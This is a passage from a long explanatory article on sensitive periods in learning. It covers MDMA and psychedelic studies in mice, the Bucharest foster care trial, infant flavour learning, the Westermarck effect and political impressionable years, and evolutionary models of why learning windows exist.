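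The behavioural experiments are better evidence that oxytocin causes the reopening. A drug that blocks oxytocin receptors stopped MDMA from reopening the period, even when the experimenters put both drugs directly into the nucleus accumbens. The researchers also reopened the period without MDMA, in adult mice genetically altered so that light made their oxytocin-releasing nerve fibres fire. Two days after half an hour of light in the nucleus accumbens, these mice learned from company.

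The drugs differ in how they begin to act on the brain. Ketanserin, which blocks a serotonin receptor called 5-HT2A, stopped LSD and psilocybin from reopening the period, but not MDMA or ketamine. In mice without a signalling protein called beta-arrestin-2, LSD and MDMA did not reopen it, but ketamine and ibogaine did. The researchers therefore looked for a later step that the drugs might share. They compared gene activity in the nucleus accumbens of mice in which the period was open and mice in which it was closed, and found 65 genes whose activity differed. Several of these help to make or remodel the extracellular matrix, the material between cells.

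Nardou and colleagues propose that the drugs cause some of this matrix to break down, which lets connections change again. Their gene measurements don't show this directly. The gene for one matrix protein, fibronectin, became more active, and the gene for an enzyme that breaks down matrix became less active, whereas one might expect the opposite. The researchers think the brain was compensating for a breakdown that had already happened. That could be right, but they had only three mice in each condition and did not test whether breaking down the matrix without a drug would reopen the period. The best evidence that it might comes from studies of vision.

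### How the visual cortex closes and reopens a period

In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered that if one of a kitten's eyes is closed for a time in its first months, few cells in its visual cortex respond to that eye after it is reopened. The same treatment has little effect on an adult cat. Neuroscientists have since used this shift in the cells' responses toward the other eye to study what begins and ends a sensitive period in cats, rats and mice.

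The period begins only when there is enough inhibition. In 1998 Takao Hensch and his colleagues studied mice that released too little of the inhibitory chemical GABA. When one eye was closed, the cortex of these mice did not shift towards the open eye as usual unless the researchers gave them diazepam (Valium), which makes GABA more effective. As the brain matures further, a mesh of proteins and sugars forms around many of the inhibitory cells and seems to stabilize their connections. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and his colleagues dissolved this mesh with an enzyme in adult rats. When they then closed one eye, the cortex shifted towards the open eye, as it would in a young animal.

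Drugs can also restore this plasticity. Nardou and colleagues cite evidence that repeated doses of ketamine do so by acting on the matrix. David Olson, who directs a psychedelics institute at the University of California, Davis, and did not take part in Dölen's work, told Lucid News that he doubted that psychedelics were the only compounds with such effects (*Psychedelics May Reopen Locked Learning Opportunities*). He said that Prozac induces similar plasticity in the visual cortex, though more slowly. *Unveiling GABA and Serotonin Interactions During Neurodevelopment to Re-Open Adult Critical Periods* (2025) describes serotonin and GABA as controlling plasticity together, during development and in adults. This may help explain why some drugs that act on serotonin can reopen a period.

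Nardou's group speculates that psychedelics could be a "master key" for reopening many sensitive periods, and lists imprinting in snow geese and song learning in finches among the known ones. But its own experiments tested only social reward learning in mice. The role of inhibition also varies. A young mouse's visual cortex needs enough inhibition for its sensitive period to begin, while in four-day-old chicks, blocking one kind of receptor for the inhibitory transmitter GABA restored imprinting.

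### Plasticity is not a new preference

Reopening a period lets an animal learn but does not determine what it will learn. The clearest example is the visual cortex. After the enzyme has dissolved the mesh, the cortex shifts towards whichever eye the experimenter leaves open. Closing a good eye can help an animal recover the use of a weak one, while closing the weak eye would make the problem worse. If both eyes stay open, a healthy cortex should not favour either.

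The same is true of the mice. Experimenters chose which bedding each mouse would share with its companions, and treated adults came to prefer that bedding. The drug itself favoured neither bedding. Dölen told The Transmitter that the drugs may not increase plasticity themselves but instead allow some other stimulus to do so. She thinks this could be why taking a drug at a party has different results from taking it with a therapist.

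Nardou's group calls this metaplasticity, a shift in how easily connections can change. Two days after a dose, signals in the nucleus accumbens were normal until the researchers added oxytocin. If the drugs had rewired the cells by themselves, the signals should have differed before then. The drugs also did not change the preference for places associated with cocaine.

The drugs also don't seem to make mice more sociable in general. In *Psilocybin modulates social behaviour in male and female mice* (2026), psilocybin did not change the animals' preference for company one or seven days after the dose, although Nardou's mice could learn from company at both two and seven days. A mouse can become better at learning where to find company without wanting company more. The two tests measure different things, so this is not a failure to replicate Nardou's result.

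It is also unclear whether a reopened period would let an animal give up something it already values. Nardou's group excluded mice with a strong initial preference for either bedding, so the treated adults had little to unlearn. Chicks that come to prefer a second object may return to the first once they have both. An adult mouse might likewise learn a new preference under MDMA and keep the old one. To find out, an experimenter would have to train it on one bedding in adolescence and another after the drug, then offer it both.

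## Do people have sensitive periods for what they come to value?

Researchers can't deprive babies of normal experience for an experiment, so they mostly look for sensitive periods in people by studying situations that arose for other reasons, such as orphanages, arranged marriages and recessions. Most of the evidence concerns attachment to a caregiver, taste in food, sexual interest in childhood companions, and political opinions. The main difficulty is separating the effects of age from those of everything else that changes with it.

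### Attachment in Bucharest

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby drew on imprinting when he argued that babies need a lasting bond with a caregiver. Bateson thinks many later attempts to connect imprinting with human attachment have been superficial, but babies and chicks do start life with some similar preferences. A newborn prefers her mother's voice, which she heard before birth, to other women's, and tends to look at face-like patterns. Babies usually become attached to particular people at seven to nine months, according to *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* (Nelson, Zeanah and Fox, 2019).

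Nelson, Zeanah and Fox also lead the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001 and is still the only randomized trial of foster care as an alternative to institutions. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* describes how the researchers screened 187 young children in six institutions, excluded 51 with serious medical conditions, and assigned the other 136 by drawing slips of paper from a hat. Half went to foster families that the project recruited and supported. The other half got "care as usual", which at first meant staying in the institution, although the Romanian authorities later moved most of them to families too.

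Before the draw, the researchers watched how each child behaved when a familiar caregiver briefly left the room and came back. Coders rated the child's attachment from 1 (none) to 5 (fully formed). Fox, Nelson and Zeanah (2017), in *The Effects of Psychosocial Deprivation on Attachment*, report that every child in a comparison group from ordinary Bucharest families scored 5, but only 3 per cent of the children in institutions did.

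In *Placement in Foster Care Enhances Quality of Attachment Among Young Institutionalized Children*, Smyke, Zeanah and colleagues (2010) assessed the children again at 42 months. In the foster care group, 49.2 per cent were securely attached, compared with 17.5 per cent of the group that got care as usual. The researchers had assigned children to the groups at random, so this is strong evidence that the foster families caused the difference. Within the foster care group, children placed before 24 months were significantly more likely to be securely attached than those placed later.

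The comparison by age is much weaker evidence, because the researchers did not assign the age at placement. It ranged from about 7 to 33 months, depending on how old each child was when the project began. Nearly all the children had entered an institution soon after birth, so a child placed at 12 months had spent about a year there and had 30 months with a family before the test, while a child placed at 30 months had spent two and a half years there and had only 12 months with a family. Children placed younger may have done better because of their age at placement, because they had suffered less deprivation, or because they had more time to get to know their foster parents. *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* points out that studies of institutions generally have trouble separating the timing of deprivation from its duration.

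It is also unclear how sharp the limit is. Nelson and colleagues list the ages at which sensitive periods "close" in the Bucharest data, including 15 months for language and 24 months for secure attachment. But if the benefit of being placed with a family declined steadily with age, children placed before 24 months would still do better on average than those placed after. *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care* notes that most studies that found no effect of age at placement covered an age range of less than 24 months. We would expect this if the decline is gradual, since it would be hard to detect over a narrow range.

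The English and Romanian Adoptees study suggests a sharper and earlier limit. It has followed 165 children whom British families adopted from Romania, most of them from institutions. Those who had spent less than six months in an institution were largely unaffected. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* describes a step change at six months, and some of the children adopted later had lasting problems. But the children were not adopted at random, and the study measured a range of problems rather than secure attachment alone, so its six-month limit and the Bucharest project's 24-month limit do not estimate the same thing.

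Secure attachment is also not quite what imprinting researchers measure, because a child can be insecure with a caregiver and still want that caregiver more than anyone else. The closest equivalent to filial imprinting in the Bucharest study is how the children treated strangers. When each child was 54 months old, an unfamiliar adult came to the door and, by arrangement with the caregiver, asked the child to leave with her. Children who had lived in institutions went with her more often than children who had always lived in families, and those in foster care were in between.

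### The Bucharest children as teenagers

Foster care had lasting benefits. Across all the assessments up to age 16 to 18, the *Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis* found that it reduced signs of reactive attachment disorder, in which a child hardly seeks comfort from anyone, by 0.61 standard deviations and indiscriminate friendliness by 0.35. Earlier placement had clear advantages in early childhood for IQ, growth and brain activity taken together, but these had faded by adolescence. By then it mattered more whether a child had stayed with the same foster family. All the foster children had been placed by 33 months, so the result doesn't show that a family would help a ten-year-old just as much.

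The latest follow-up of attachment itself is less encouraging. In *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents*, Hare, Psouni and colleagues (2025) asked 121 participants, about 16 years old, to make up stories from sets of words. One set suggested a child who has to tell a parent about a bad maths test. Coders gave high scores to stories in which someone notices the trouble and helps. Teenagers who had never lived in an institution averaged 4.15 out of 7, compared with 3.69 for those who had. The foster care group averaged 3.79 and the group with care as usual 3.60, not a significant difference (p = 0.31).

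This doesn't show that the early benefit had disappeared. With 46 and 47 teenagers in the two groups, the data are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage of foster care to an advantage of about 0.6 standard deviations. The test may also partly measure storytelling skill. A more recent follow-up, *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care*, covers participants at an average age of 22.6 but concerns only their physical health.

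Hare and colleagues also found that care at 8 and 12 years predicted higher scores for the teenagers' stories, while care at 30 and 42 months did not. We would expect the opposite if early care leaves a permanent mark. However, the researchers rated the early care from 90-minute videos and the later care from long acquaintance with the families, so the later ratings may simply have been more accurate.

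Nelson and colleagues class human attachment as a sensitive period but suggest that filial imprinting in animals is a critical one. The experiments that reversed chicks' preferences cast doubt on that contrast. Nelson and colleagues also suggest that deprivation may have kept the children's sensitive period open for longer, as blank light seemed to do for ducklings.

### Bitter milk

Taste is easier to study, because experimenters can safely change what a baby drinks. According to *Are There Sensitive Periods for Food Acceptance in Infancy?*, babies are born liking sweet tastes and rejecting bitter ones, and they learn their other taste preferences through exposure. The American researcher Julie Mennella used protein hydrolysate formula, in which the milk proteins are already broken down. It is nutritious but tastes bitter, sour and savoury.

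In *The timing and duration of a sensitive period in human flavor learning*, Mennella, Lukasewycz and colleagues (2011) studied healthy infants whose parents had already chosen to feed them formula. They randomly assigned the infants to six groups that differed in when and for how long they got a bitter formula. According to *Infant feeding*, babies who switched to it before 3.5 months accepted it readily. Those who switched at 3.5 months accepted it less well, though longer exposure helped. In an earlier study, babies had been hard to switch at four months or later. Mennella and her colleagues concluded that the sensitive period begins to close at about 3.5 months.

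This is better evidence about timing than the Bucharest data because here the researchers assigned the age of exposure at random. Its main weakness is probably its small sample. A trial registration from the Monell Chemical Senses Center with the same six-group design, *Sensitive Periods in Early Flavor Learning*, lists a planned 10 to 15 infants per group. With so few babies, it would be hard to tell whether the limit is at three months or four.

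How long a baby drinks hydrolysate formula also matters. *Considering Nature and Nurture in the Etiology and Prevention of Picky Eating* describes a study in which infants who had drunk it for three or eight months ate more savoury broth relative to plain broth than infants fed ordinary formula did. Infants who had drunk hydrolysate for only one month did not differ from the ordinary formula group.

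The effect can last for years but seems narrow. *Early Eating Behaviours and Food Acceptance Revisited* reports that children who had drunk hydrolysate as babies still accepted it easily later in childhood, and preferred sour juices at four to five years. Because families had chosen the formulas, the children may have differed in other ways. In another study, babies fed hydrolysate did not eat more broccoli than other babies, although broccoli is also bitter. The effect also seemed narrow in breastfeeding trials, where mothers passed on vegetable flavours in their milk. One month of exposure worked best if it began two weeks after birth, but according to *Obesogenic Programming Effects during Lactation* it did not make babies more willing to eat new flavours.

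Children begin learning about flavours before birth. *Do Human Fetuses Form Long-Lasting Chemosensory Memories?* followed children whose mothers had repeatedly consumed either carrot or kale from the 36th week of pregnancy. At age three, the children made fewer negative faces at the smell of the vegetable they had been exposed to in the womb than at the smell of the other vegetable. The study included only 12 children.

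People also keep learning to like foods after infancy. In *A Comparison of Mere-Exposure, Flavor–Flavor and Flavor–Nutrient Learning Strategies*, adults came to like plain fava beans more after eating them 12 times. Two other groups, who ate the beans with added flavours or nutrients, did not. Those groups were older on average, and the researchers wondered whether they had passed the age for this kind of learning, but the different treatments could equally explain the result. Babies who accept bitter milk at two months overcome an inborn dislike of bitterness unusually easily, but adults also overcome it when they learn to enjoy coffee or beer.

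### Growing up together

Quail prefer cousins to the siblings they grew up with, and McCabe cites evidence that people also prefer slight novelty in a sexual partner. In *The History of Human Marriage* (1891), the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together from early childhood are usually not sexually attracted to each other as adults. This would prevent most sibling incest without anyone having to recognize a relative. To test his proposal, researchers need unrelated people who were raised together like siblings, as animals are in cross-fostering experiments.

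The anthropologist Arthur Wolf studied marriages between people raised together in northern Taiwan. Until the middle of the twentieth century, many families there adopted a baby or young girl and raised her as their son's future wife. The parents told the couple to marry when they were old enough. Other couples in the same villages had a conventional arranged marriage and often met as adults, so Wolf could compare two kinds of arranged marriage. In his 1970 study, about 24 per cent of 132 marriages between partners raised together had ended in divorce or separation, compared with about 1 per cent of 171 conventional ones. The couples raised together also had roughly 30 per cent fewer children.

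Wolf later extended the work to records of more than 14,000 women and found that the effect depended on how old the girl was when she joined the family. Fertility was lowest and divorce most common among women who had arrived before about age three. He took this as evidence of a sensitive period.

Critics gave other reasons why these marriages might have gone badly. Families often treated adopted daughters harshly, which could have harmed their health. These marriages were also cheap and had low prestige, so the couple might have resented them. Wolf answered the first objection by looking at adopted girls who married somebody else, and found that their fertility was about normal. Low prestige doesn't explain the effect of age at adoption well, since a girl adopted at eight had the same kind of wedding as one adopted at one. But a girl adopted earlier had also lived with her future husband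 for longer, so the age at which the experience began is tied to how long it lasted, as in Bucharest.

The second set of data comes from Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements where children once slept and spent their days in small groups of the same age. The sociologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people who had grown up in kibbutzim and reported in 1971 that only 14 were between members of the same group. None of these 14 couples had been together throughout their first six years. Nobody had arranged or forbidden such marriages, so Shepher concluded that the children had become sexually indifferent to each other by the age of six.

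Whether 14 is small depends on how many such marriages we would expect without any aversion. Suppose a typical person had eight classmates of the opposite sex and chose at random among 400 possible partners. Then 2 per cent of the marriages, or about 55, would be between classmates. With 2,000 possible partners, the expected number is only 11. Women tended to marry men a few years older, and military service introduced young people to many others, so the lower figure may be realistic. We cannot tell from Shepher's data which pool size is right.

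Marriage is also an indirect measure of attraction. Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed 60 people who had grown up in kibbutzim and reported in 2009 that many had been attracted to members of their group, while few described anything like disgust. Shor and Simchai thought the group's closeness had discouraged people from acting on their attraction. The adults may have misremembered their adolescence, but the interviews make it hard to claim that growing up together reliably removes attraction.

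Taiwan provides the better evidence of the two, but even there the effect is a matter of degree. About three-quarters of the couples in Wolf's earlier study stayed together, and most such couples had children. If there is a sensitive period, people probably inherit a rule for treating whoever shares their early home as a sibling, which doesn't require a template of what a sibling looks like.

### The impressionable years

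Political scientists have proposed a much later period. According to the impressionable years hypothesis, people form lasting political attitudes in late adolescence and early adulthood, and change them much less afterwards.

Testing it requires separating three influences. Age matters if people change as they get older, period matters if events in a particular year affect everyone, and generation matters if people born at different times stay different. Suppose a survey scores how conservative people are, and that all three influences are simple trends:

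score = a × age + p × year of survey + g × year of birth

A person's year of birth is the year of the survey minus their age, so if we add 1 to a, add 1 to g and subtract 1 from p, every prediction stays the same. The same survey data can therefore fit either a rise in conservatism with age or a difference between generations, and more surveys won't show which is right. Researchers can still detect departures from a steady trend, such as one generation that stands out from those just before and after it. To separate the steady trends themselves, they need an additional assumption or a different kind of data.

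Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin measured change directly, using surveys from 1956–1960, 1972–1976 and 1980 in which the same Americans were interviewed several times. They had to allow for careless answers, since people may give different replies without having changed their minds. Random errors make any two interviews disagree by about the same amount, while real changes build up over time, so three or more interviews can help to separate them. In 1989 Krosnick and Alwin reported that attitudes were least stable among people aged 18 to 25, and about equally stable in all the older groups. People over 65 gave less consistent answers, but this turned out to be random error.

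Each survey covered only a few years, and young Americans had particular reasons to change their minds around 1972. In later work, Krosnick and Penny Visser (1998) found that people were more open to changing their attitudes in early and late adulthood than in middle age. A sensitive period that closes for good would produce only the early peak.

Yair Ghitza and Andrew Gelman used presidential elections to estimate how much each year of life shapes a voter's party preference. In their model, a popular president attracts people to his party and an unpopular one drives them away. Each voter's preference is the sum of these influences, weighted by the voter's age at the time. The weights were highest between about 14 and 24, and an event at 18 counted about three times as much as one at 40. The model explained most of the variation in voting trends over half a century, though it worked best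 for white voters. It also assumes that the weights are the same for every generation. Because their results sort voters into just five broad generations, the good fit rests on fewer independent cases than there were people surveyed.

Paola Giuliano and Antonio Spilimbergo used a better comparison in *Growing Up in a Recession*. American regions have had recessions at different times, so of two people of the same age, interviewed in the same year, one may have lived through a recession as a young adult and the other not. People who had lived through a severe recession between 18 and 25 were more likely to believe that success depends on luck, and to want the government to redistribute income. Recessions at other ages had little or no effect. This comparison rules out influences that affected the whole country or generation equally. But people who start work in a recession often earn less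 for years, so their opinions may partly reflect how they are living now.

Other economic attitudes don't follow the same pattern. Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel found in 2011 that Americans who had experienced low stock returns were less willing to invest in shares. Returns from decades earlier still had some influence, but recent ones had more.

People could become harder to persuade with age even without a sensitive period. Suppose a person's opinion is the average of every year's political experience since the age of 15. At 18 she has three years behind her, so the next year counts for a quarter of the average. At 25 it counts for one-eleventh, and at 45 for one thirty-first. Her opinions would change quickly at first and then settle, much as Krosnick and Alwin found, although she learns in the same way all her life. But when she is 60, the year she was 18 would count no more than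 the year she was 40. Ghitza and Gelman's estimates are therefore better evidence that early adulthood is special, if their assumptions are right.

### How the four compare

| What people come to value | Is there a period? | How sharp is its end? | Can later experience change the result? | Is there an inborn target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A caregiver | Probably, in the first years | Unclear; estimates range from 6 to 24 months | Yes, to a large extent | A rough one: faces and responsive people |
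| Bitter or sour flavours | Yes, for easy acceptance | Fairly gradual, from about 3.5 months | Yes, with repeated exposure | Sweet liked, bitter rejected |
| Sexual distance from childhood companions | Possibly, before about age 3 to 6 | Unclear | Little direct evidence | A rule about who counts as a sibling, at most |
| Political and economic views | Possibly, from about 14 to 25 | Gradual | Yes | None for a party or policy |

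None of these is a critical period in the strict sense. The bitter formula trial is the best evidence that timing itself matters, but it concerns the least important of the four preferences. The political studies include by far the most people but provide the weakest evidence for anything like a biological timer. Leaving home, voting for the first time and looking for work would make early adulthood influential even if the brain learned equally well at every age. Twin studies suggest that genes influence political attitudes, but people can't inherit a preference for a specific party that was founded after they were born.

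These findings imply very little about moral values, because liking a flavour or needing a particular person is different from judging that something is right. A few other findings come closer. Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides reported in 2003 that people who had lived longer with an opposite-sex sibling as children judged sibling incest by other people to be more wrong. An aversion learned at home may therefore strengthen a moral judgement, though people who grow up without siblings condemn incest too. Fox and colleagues report that boys in the Bucharest project who were more securely attached at 42 months had fewer callous and unemotional traits at age 12. These traits concern how much a boy cares about others rather than which principles he holds, and the researchers don't link the result to a particular age at placement.

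Moral opinions can also change well after early adulthood. Support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose in every generation between 1988 and 2010. The sociologist Dawn Baunach analysed the survey data and attributed most of the rise to people changing their minds, and much less to younger generations replacing older ones.

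## Why would evolution confine learning to a period?

Natural selection has often produced animals that learn some things mainly when they are young, even though an animal that learned equally well at any age could always correct an early mistake. Biologists usually explain this as a trade-off. An animal that waits can gather more evidence before it commits itself, but waiting also has disadvantages.

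Being able to learn at all has disadvantages, and *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development* (Fawcett and Frankenhuis, 2015) lists three. An animal has to build and maintain the nervous system that learning requires, it uses energy whenever it learns, and it may learn the wrong thing. Experiments on fruit flies support the first two. When researchers bred flies for better learning, the larvae survived less well under competition. Adult flies that formed long-term memories were less able to withstand starvation and drying out. *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods* (Frankenhuis and Walasek, 2019) reports that hungry flies stop forming long-term memories of unpleasant experiences and start again when they are fed.

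To show how learning the wrong thing can do harm, Fawcett and Frankenhuis give the example of birds that always lay their eggs in other species' nests, as many cuckoos do. A young bird that learned from its foster family what a mate should look like would court the wrong species. They argue that its sexual imprinting should therefore stay switched off until it has left the nest.

For evolution to concentrate learning in youth, learning has to become less useful or have greater drawbacks as the animal gets older. A drawback that stays the same throughout life can't explain the timing. Learning can become less useful simply because the animal has already learned something.

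### Why each cue is worth less than the last

Suppose a young animal lives either in a dangerous place, where it should grow armour, or in a safe one, where it should not. The two are equally likely. Now and then it gets a cue, such as the presence or absence of a predator's smell, that is right 80 per cent of the time. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising an estimate in the light of evidence, gives the effect of each cue:

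new odds of danger = old odds × (chance of the cue in a dangerous place ÷ chance of the cue in a safe place)

A danger cue multiplies the odds of danger by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. Starting from even odds, three danger cues in a row raise the odds to 4 to 1, then 16 to 1, then 64 to 1. The probability of danger rises from 50 per cent to 80, 94 and 98.5 per cent, so the first cue adds 30 percentage points, the second 14 and the third only about 4.

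Contradictory evidence has less effect over time in the same way. After one danger cue, a safety cue would return the animal's estimate of danger to 50 per cent. After three danger cues, it would lower the estimate only to 94 per cent, and the animal should go on growing armour. Only after four safety cues in a row would safety be more likely than danger.

The animal applies the same rule to every cue and becomes harder to influence only because it already has a good estimate. This requires neither a timer nor a conscious grasp of probability. The self-ending account of imprinting and the 1994 network model also involve no timer. Fawcett and Frankenhuis conclude that, in a stable world, biologists should expect sensitivity to decline with age unless something prevents it.

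One exception is an animal that inherits the wrong expectation. If its ancestors lived mostly in safe places, it might start with a 5 per cent estimate of danger. Four danger cues would then raise the estimate to 17, 46, 77 and 93 per cent, so the third cue would have the greatest effect. Such cases should be rare, because natural selection would tend to remove an expectation that was usually wrong. The exception may also depend on the model allowing only two possible worlds. In a model with 100, Stamps and Krishnan found that uncertainty always fell fastest at the start.

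### When to stop looking

In 2011 Willem Frankenhuis and Karthik Panchanathan built a model in which looking for evidence uses up time. An animal has a fixed number of steps to grow up, and at each step it can either sample a cue or adjust its body towards one of two forms. The environment never changes, the cues are equally reliable throughout, and the animal's breeding success depends on how well its finished body suits its environment.

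A simplified version with invented scores shows what the animal gains and loses by waiting. The animal has ten days to grow, and it spends each day either taking a cue that is right 80 per cent of the time or building its form. It gains a point for each day of building if the form is right and loses a point if it is wrong.

| Number of cues | How often the animal chooses correctly | Days left to build | Average score |
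|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 9 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 90% | 7 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 94% | 5 | 4.4 |

With five cues the animal is right more often than with three, but it has too little time left to benefit. It does better still if when it stops depends on whether the cues agree. If it takes two cues, starts building when they agree, and takes one more when they disagree, its average score is 6.1.

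The full model also produced a sensitive period early in life, when animals sampled cues before they built. Animals whose cues happened to agree stopped sampling sooner, so the period's length varied between individuals even though they all followed the same policy.

Panchanathan and Frankenhuis (2016), in *The evolution of sensitive periods in a model of incremental development*, removed the conflict between receiving cues and building a body by letting their model animal do both at once throughout its growth. The animal was penalised for building the wrong form. Its sensitivity to cues still declined, and declined faster when the cues were more reliable. In some cases the animal did best to continue with its original form even after new cues made that form less likely to be the right one, because adding to half-finished armour, for example, could be worth more than starting on something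 else.

### Better cues and changing worlds

In both models, a cue is equally reliable at every age. If reliability changes with age, the most influential cue may come later. The next table again starts from 50 per cent, with three cues that all agree.

| Reliability of the three cues | Estimate after each cue | Most influential cue |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80%, 80% | 80%, 94%, 98.5% | First |
| 95%, 75%, 55% | 95%, 98.3%, 98.6% | First |
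| 55%, 75%, 95% | 55%, 79%, 98.6% | Second |

When the cues become more reliable with age, the second cue still has more effect than the third, even though the third is much more reliable, because the animal has less left to learn by the time it gets the third.

Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2021), in *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies*, found the same pattern in a model with 20 steps and cue reliabilities between 55 and 95 per cent. They simulated pairs of identical twins, separated each pair at a certain age, and from then on gave one twin the opposite of every cue the other received. The more the twins differed as adults, the more sensitive to cues they must have been at separation. Sensitivity peaked halfway through growth if cue reliability rose with age, or rose and then fell. If reliability only fell, sensitivity peaked early.

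However, the later peak depends on how one measures sensitivity. It appeared only when the researchers allowed for the fact that twins separated late have less time to grow apart. When they measured the total difference between the adult twins, early separation always mattered most.

A world that changes during an animal's life has a bigger effect, because old evidence goes out of date and new evidence stays valuable. Suppose the animal is 98.5 per cent sure of danger, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the world switches before the next cue. Its estimate should fall to 89 per cent while it waits. A safety cue would then lower it to 66 per cent, compared with 94 per cent in a world that never switches.

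*Sensitive periods, but not critical periods, evolve in a fluctuating environment* (Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan, 2022) models an environment that can switch at each of ten steps of growth and again in adulthood. If it switches often, sensitivity is greatest towards the end of growth, because the latest cues best predict adult conditions. If it switches rarely, sensitivity can peak at the beginning, in the middle or at the end, depending mainly on how reliable the cues are. With very unreliable cues, sensitivity can also stay constant, so that there is no sensitive period.

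Whenever learning was worthwhile in this model, some sensitivity remained to the end of growth. Critical periods in the strict sense evolved only in the models with a stable world. Learning was not worthwhile if one state of the world was more common and adulthood was long, or the cues were right only 55 per cent of the time. In those cases, the animal did best to ignore what it saw and prepare for the more common state.

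In these two models, a limited time to grow and a penalty for a poor match are enough to produce a sensitive period, even though neither model includes any disadvantage to keeping the nervous system changeable. The disadvantages seen in fruit flies may shorten such periods in real animals.

### What the chick and the finch need

A chick needs to recognize its mother within days, while it is small and easy prey. Bateson argues that a chick that learns too early may not have seen its mother from enough angles to recognize her quickly, while one that learns too late may approach hostile adults and be attacked. The best time to learn therefore depends partly on how soon parents learn to recognize their own young and start driving others away.

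The chick's evidence probably also becomes less reliable with age. Just after hatching, almost any large moving thing beside it is its mother, but later it may meet other hens. We should therefore expect an early sensitive period, as in the row of the table where reliability falls.

It is less obvious why chicks kept in the dark lose the ability to imprint by the fourth day. They have seen no evidence, so by Bayes' theorem alone they should be as ready to imprint as when they hatched. But in the wild, nearly every chick alive on its fourth day has met its mother, so natural selection would do little to preserve the ability in chicks that haven't, especially if keeping it has disadvantages. The models describe what an animal should do, not how it does it, and a hormone that rises and falls on schedule might work nearly as well as weighing the evidence.

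A chick's mother stays the same bird, so models that assume a stable environment would allow the chick's sensitivity to fall to zero. But real chicks can still replace one companion with another. The conflict is minor because the models treat each step of growth as irreversible, as with growing armour, whereas a preference can weaken. A mother can also die, so the chick's world is not perfectly stable.

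A zebra finch doesn't need to know what a mate looks like until it is mature, so it loses little by keeping its preference open until then. But its family members are its most reliable examples of its own species, so it shouldn't ignore them while it is young. A finch should therefore start learning in the nest and remain able to revise its preference until it begins to court, which is roughly what the two-stage account of sexual imprinting proposes. Its siblings may also become better examples as they grow, because they come to look more like potential mates than they did as nestlings.

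The models may explain why, in Bischof and Clayton's experiment, the first adult female had much more influence on males that had grown up with both species. These males had received mixed evidence early on, while males reared entirely by zebra finches had received consistent evidence. However, nobody designed the models for finches, and an inborn bias could explain the same result.

### Why the target is so loose

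Natural selection can build knowledge into an animal only if the same knowledge was useful to many generations of its ancestors. Fawcett and Frankenhuis illustrate this with soapberry bugs, which are seed-eating insects. In Oklahoma, the ratio of males to females varies unpredictably, and males adjust how closely they guard their mates to the ratio they have experienced. In Florida, the ratio is stable, and males didn't change how closely they guarded their mates when researchers exposed them to different ratios in the laboratory.

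A chick's mother will predictably have a head and neck and move like an animal. Her individual appearance changes with every generation, so the chick has to learn it. On this reasoning, we should expect chicks to have an inborn preference for heads and to learn about one particular head.

This doesn't explain why the preference isn't at least limited to hens, when a chick drawn to a polecat's head might be killed. McCabe suggests that such a broad preference is safe enough if it becomes active only when the chick is mildly stressed, for instance because it is alone, and if there are more chickens than predators around. A lost chick that approaches the nearest animal will then probably find an adult that protects it, even if that adult isn't its mother. The first condition fits the finding that handling a chick brings out its preference for a stuffed hen. Testing the second would require counting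 the animals that lost chicks meet.

### Can such explanations be tested?

Evolutionary explanations like this are easy to invent once the facts are known. We could say that Lorenz's curlews had a more detailed template than his greylags because a young curlew gets less reliable cues, or because a gosling's mother is easier to identify by her position beside the nest. If the greylags had had the more detailed template, we could have reversed the explanation. Only measurements at real nests would prevent us from fitting the explanation to either result, and Walasek and colleagues acknowledge that for many species and traits, biologists know little about how reliable cues are or how fast conditions change.

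Sensitive periods may also be by-products of how brains develop, with no function of their own. *What Do Evolutionary Models Teach Us About Sensitive Periods in Psychological Development?* accepts that this may be true in some cases, but argues against it as a general explanation because their timing varies so much between species, between individuals of one species, and between traits in one individual. By-products can vary too, though, since brains develop differently from one another, and so do the parts of a single brain. The variation would be better evidence against the by-product explanation if it followed the pattern that evolutionary models predict.

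Some evidence fits models in which animals stay sensitive until they have enough reliable information. Rats raised in constant white noise, which masks useful sounds, take much longer than usual to develop specialized hearing. But Chang and Merzenich published that result in 2003, well before these models, so it did not test a prediction made in advance.

A later experiment on fruit flies tested a prediction made in advance. If animals with different expectations receive the same cue, those whose expectations it contradicts should change more. Frankenhuis and Walasek describe larvae that differed in how much they liked the fruity smell of ethyl acetate. After the researchers paired the smell with something unpleasant, the larvae that had liked it changed their behaviour more than those that had disliked it.

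This result supports the Bayesian part of the models but provides little evidence about sensitive periods, because the study did not compare the same experience at different ages. Larvae that already disliked the smell also had less room to dislike it more. Ordinary theories of conditioning, in which animals learn most from what surprises them, make the same prediction.

The models have been more useful in research on when animals start to breed. A popular theory held that a harsh childhood prepares an animal for a harsh adulthood by making it mature early. Mathematical models showed that this would benefit a long-lived animal only if conditions hardly changed between infancy and adulthood and early cues were very accurate. A rival theory was that early hardship damages the body and shortens the animal's expected life, which makes early breeding worthwhile whatever conditions are like in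 adulthood.

Frankenhuis and Walasek cite a study of wild macaques in South-East Asia, where food in infancy does not predict food in adulthood. Infants that got less energy because their mothers were stressed nevertheless grew faster, as the second theory predicts. The study measured growth, not the age at which the animals bred, but it shows that such models can help distinguish between two plausible explanations.

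The models' predictions about how long sensitive periods last in people have had less attention. The models predict that children lose their sensitivity sooner if their surroundings match those of their parents, or if their experiences are more consistent. In 2019, Frankenhuis and Walasek knew of no test of either prediction. *The evolution of sensitive periods beyond early ontogeny* (2025) concluded that biologists still know little about why natural selection favours early sensitive periods for some traits and later ones for others.

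## Would an artificial learner lack the timing and the template?

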